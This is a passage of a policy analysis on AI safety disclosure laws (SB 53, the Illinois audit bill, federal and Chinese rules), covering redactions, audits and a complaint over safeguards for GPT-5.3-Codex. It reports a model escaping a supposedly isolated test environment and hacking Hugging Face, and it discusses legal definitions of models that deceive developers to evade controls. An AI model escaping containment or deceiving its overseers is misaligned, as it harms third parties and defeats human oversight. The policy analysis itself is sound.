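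The clause does not require the developer to give anyone the full text, get redactions approved in advance, or tell readers whether the missing material would change their view of the conclusions. The five-year rule mainly preserves evidence for an investigator who later suspects an improper redaction. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the full documents from the start, unless national security law prevents it.

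In its system card for GPT-6.2, for example, OpenAI withheld the name of a mobile operating system with an unfixed flaw, but readers still know what kind of detail is missing and why, as the clause calls for. Public safety is an obvious justification for withholding the name, and it will weaken once a fix is available.

OpenAI may not have needed the clause, because the law requires only a summary, and every summary leaves things out. A developer that redacts an alarm threshold has to explain the redaction, but one that never includes the threshold in its summary arguably has nothing to explain. For example, if Anthropic's unstated CB-2 threshold counts as an ordinary omission, the duty to explain redactions does not apply to it.

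The clause's main weakness is that it works badly for a summary, where the developer decides what to include, though it works well for a document that the law requires in full. A law could fix this by listing the facts that every summary must contain, so that leaving one out would count as a redaction.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year, and the auditor can see information that the public cannot.

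The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill, gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must describe any material failure to comply, explain how it did the audit, and disclose conflicts of interest.

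Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself. SecureBio promises under its own standard to tell readers whether redactions affect the conclusions, but the bill does not require auditors to do this. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider entitled to see the full report.

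The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks, reports and redactions, but does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is any good. If a framework calls for only one easy virology test, and the developer runs it and reports the result accurately, the auditor could correctly find full compliance. That finding would not show that the developer's models are safe.

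Even so, the audit could catch things that readers of a system card would miss. For example, an auditor could compare a published summary with the full results and find that the developer had left out its worst score. That omission could make the summary misleading, which the law forbids.

### The first complaint under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The first public accusation under the law came about six weeks after it took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework's promises about safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

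OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitutes.

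The two sides therefore disagreed about what a published promise meant and how strong a test was. Outsiders could read the promise and debate its meaning, but the test was much harder for them to judge because the law required only a summary of the evidence.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since then, and nobody seems to have published a systematic study of whether developers comply. In February 2026, the state's Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official system for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, though it had given developers an address to write to.

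States can also use other laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks when they released ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the hacking of Hugging Face, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The group was relying on consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

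The Hugging Face case also shows why officials may need those older laws. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone might meet neither definition.

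### Do the penalties make developers say less?

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might respond by cutting every sentence the law does not require, because an extra detail could turn out to be wrong and leaving it out is usually safe. The law encourages developers to publish more than the minimum but does not reward them for doing so.

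The fines alone are too small to explain much of what developers withhold. If a company thought there was a 1% chance that the state would prove a sentence misleading, the expected fine would be at most $10,000. The law also protects statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. An honest report that a model scored 64%, with a note about the test's weaknesses, should be protected even if a better test later gives 80%. Fear of private lawsuits and bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to publish less.

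The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers every company that trains a model above the computing threshold, but only companies with revenue above $500 million can be fined for breaking it.

The law firm ZwillGen warns readers about liability for misleading statements, but also advises them not to redact so much that their disclosures become useless. OpenAI's autumn 2026 system cards explained more about its tests than its 2025 reports did, so the law has not obviously stopped the company from disclosing information. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would have published even more without the law.

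The rule that developers must follow their own frameworks may have a stronger effect. OpenAI got into trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework contained a fairly specific promise, and a vaguer one would have been harder to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least notice when a promise becomes weaker.

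The economic argument that silence looks like bad news assumes that companies cannot lie about what they do publish. The ban on false statements makes that assumption more realistic, but only if someone can discover a lie about private results. SB 53 helps by protecting employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer cannot punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, or use a contract to stop them.

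### The White House accord, Congress and China

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives' meeting with Trump in late September as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

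Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline requires publication. If the auditors' findings stay private, the public will learn only that an audit took place. Illinois's auditors start a year later, but their reports will be public in redacted form.

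Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would get its information:

- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would give the new regulator a role in evaluating models but, in its revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
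- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer would presumably have to show the regulator its evidence first.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see material that no system card contains.

These provisions would mostly inform the government. The public would benefit only if the regulator also had to publish its findings or explain its decisions, as the dispute over the White House's unpublished testing framework shows. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's reporting requirements would remain.

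In China, too, most of the required information goes to the government. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but companies do not have to publish their assessments. This may help explain why SemiAnalysis found so few published safety results from Chinese developers. Many of the required checks concern political and other forbidden content, so even full publication of the assessments would reveal little about whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

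### Fixed or flexible reporting duties

SB 53 mostly lets developers decide what a good report contains instead of listing exactly what they must report. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic supported this approach and preferred disclosure duties to detailed technical requirements.

The best argument for flexibility is that testing changes quickly. A law that copied STREAM's 2025 checklist would already be out of date, because it would not require developers to report whether the model seemed to recognise the test. Fixed rules for the tests themselves can become outdated even faster. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires at least 2,000 questions in a company's test bank and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. A company can meet both requirements with questions that have become too easy.

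Supporters of fixed duties can cite the California Legislature's reasons for passing SB 53. It found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it, so two developers can summarize the same kind of test in ways that nobody can compare. Fixed duties are also easier to enforce, because an official can quickly check whether a report gives the number of questions but may need a lawsuit to establish whether a summary is adequate.

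Illinois's bill would require summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare hundreds of reports. But the results would be comparable only if the bill also standardized what developers report, because a score from one developer can't be compared with another's statement that its model was below the threshold.

Much of the conflict disappears if the law specifies which questions developers must answer but lets them choose the tests. For example, a rule could require every report to state whether safeguards were on during testing, without naming a benchmark. Such a rule would still need updating, which is easier in some states than in others. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to a few definitions, but the legislature has to pass them. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting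 or publication requirements by regulation.

New York's approach would leave developers less certain about what they must publish, and different states might eventually require different things. California is also considering changes. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the state recommended new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. But a developer normally writes one system card for each model, so if New York required the card to include the testing budget or the alarm threshold, readers everywhere would probably see them.
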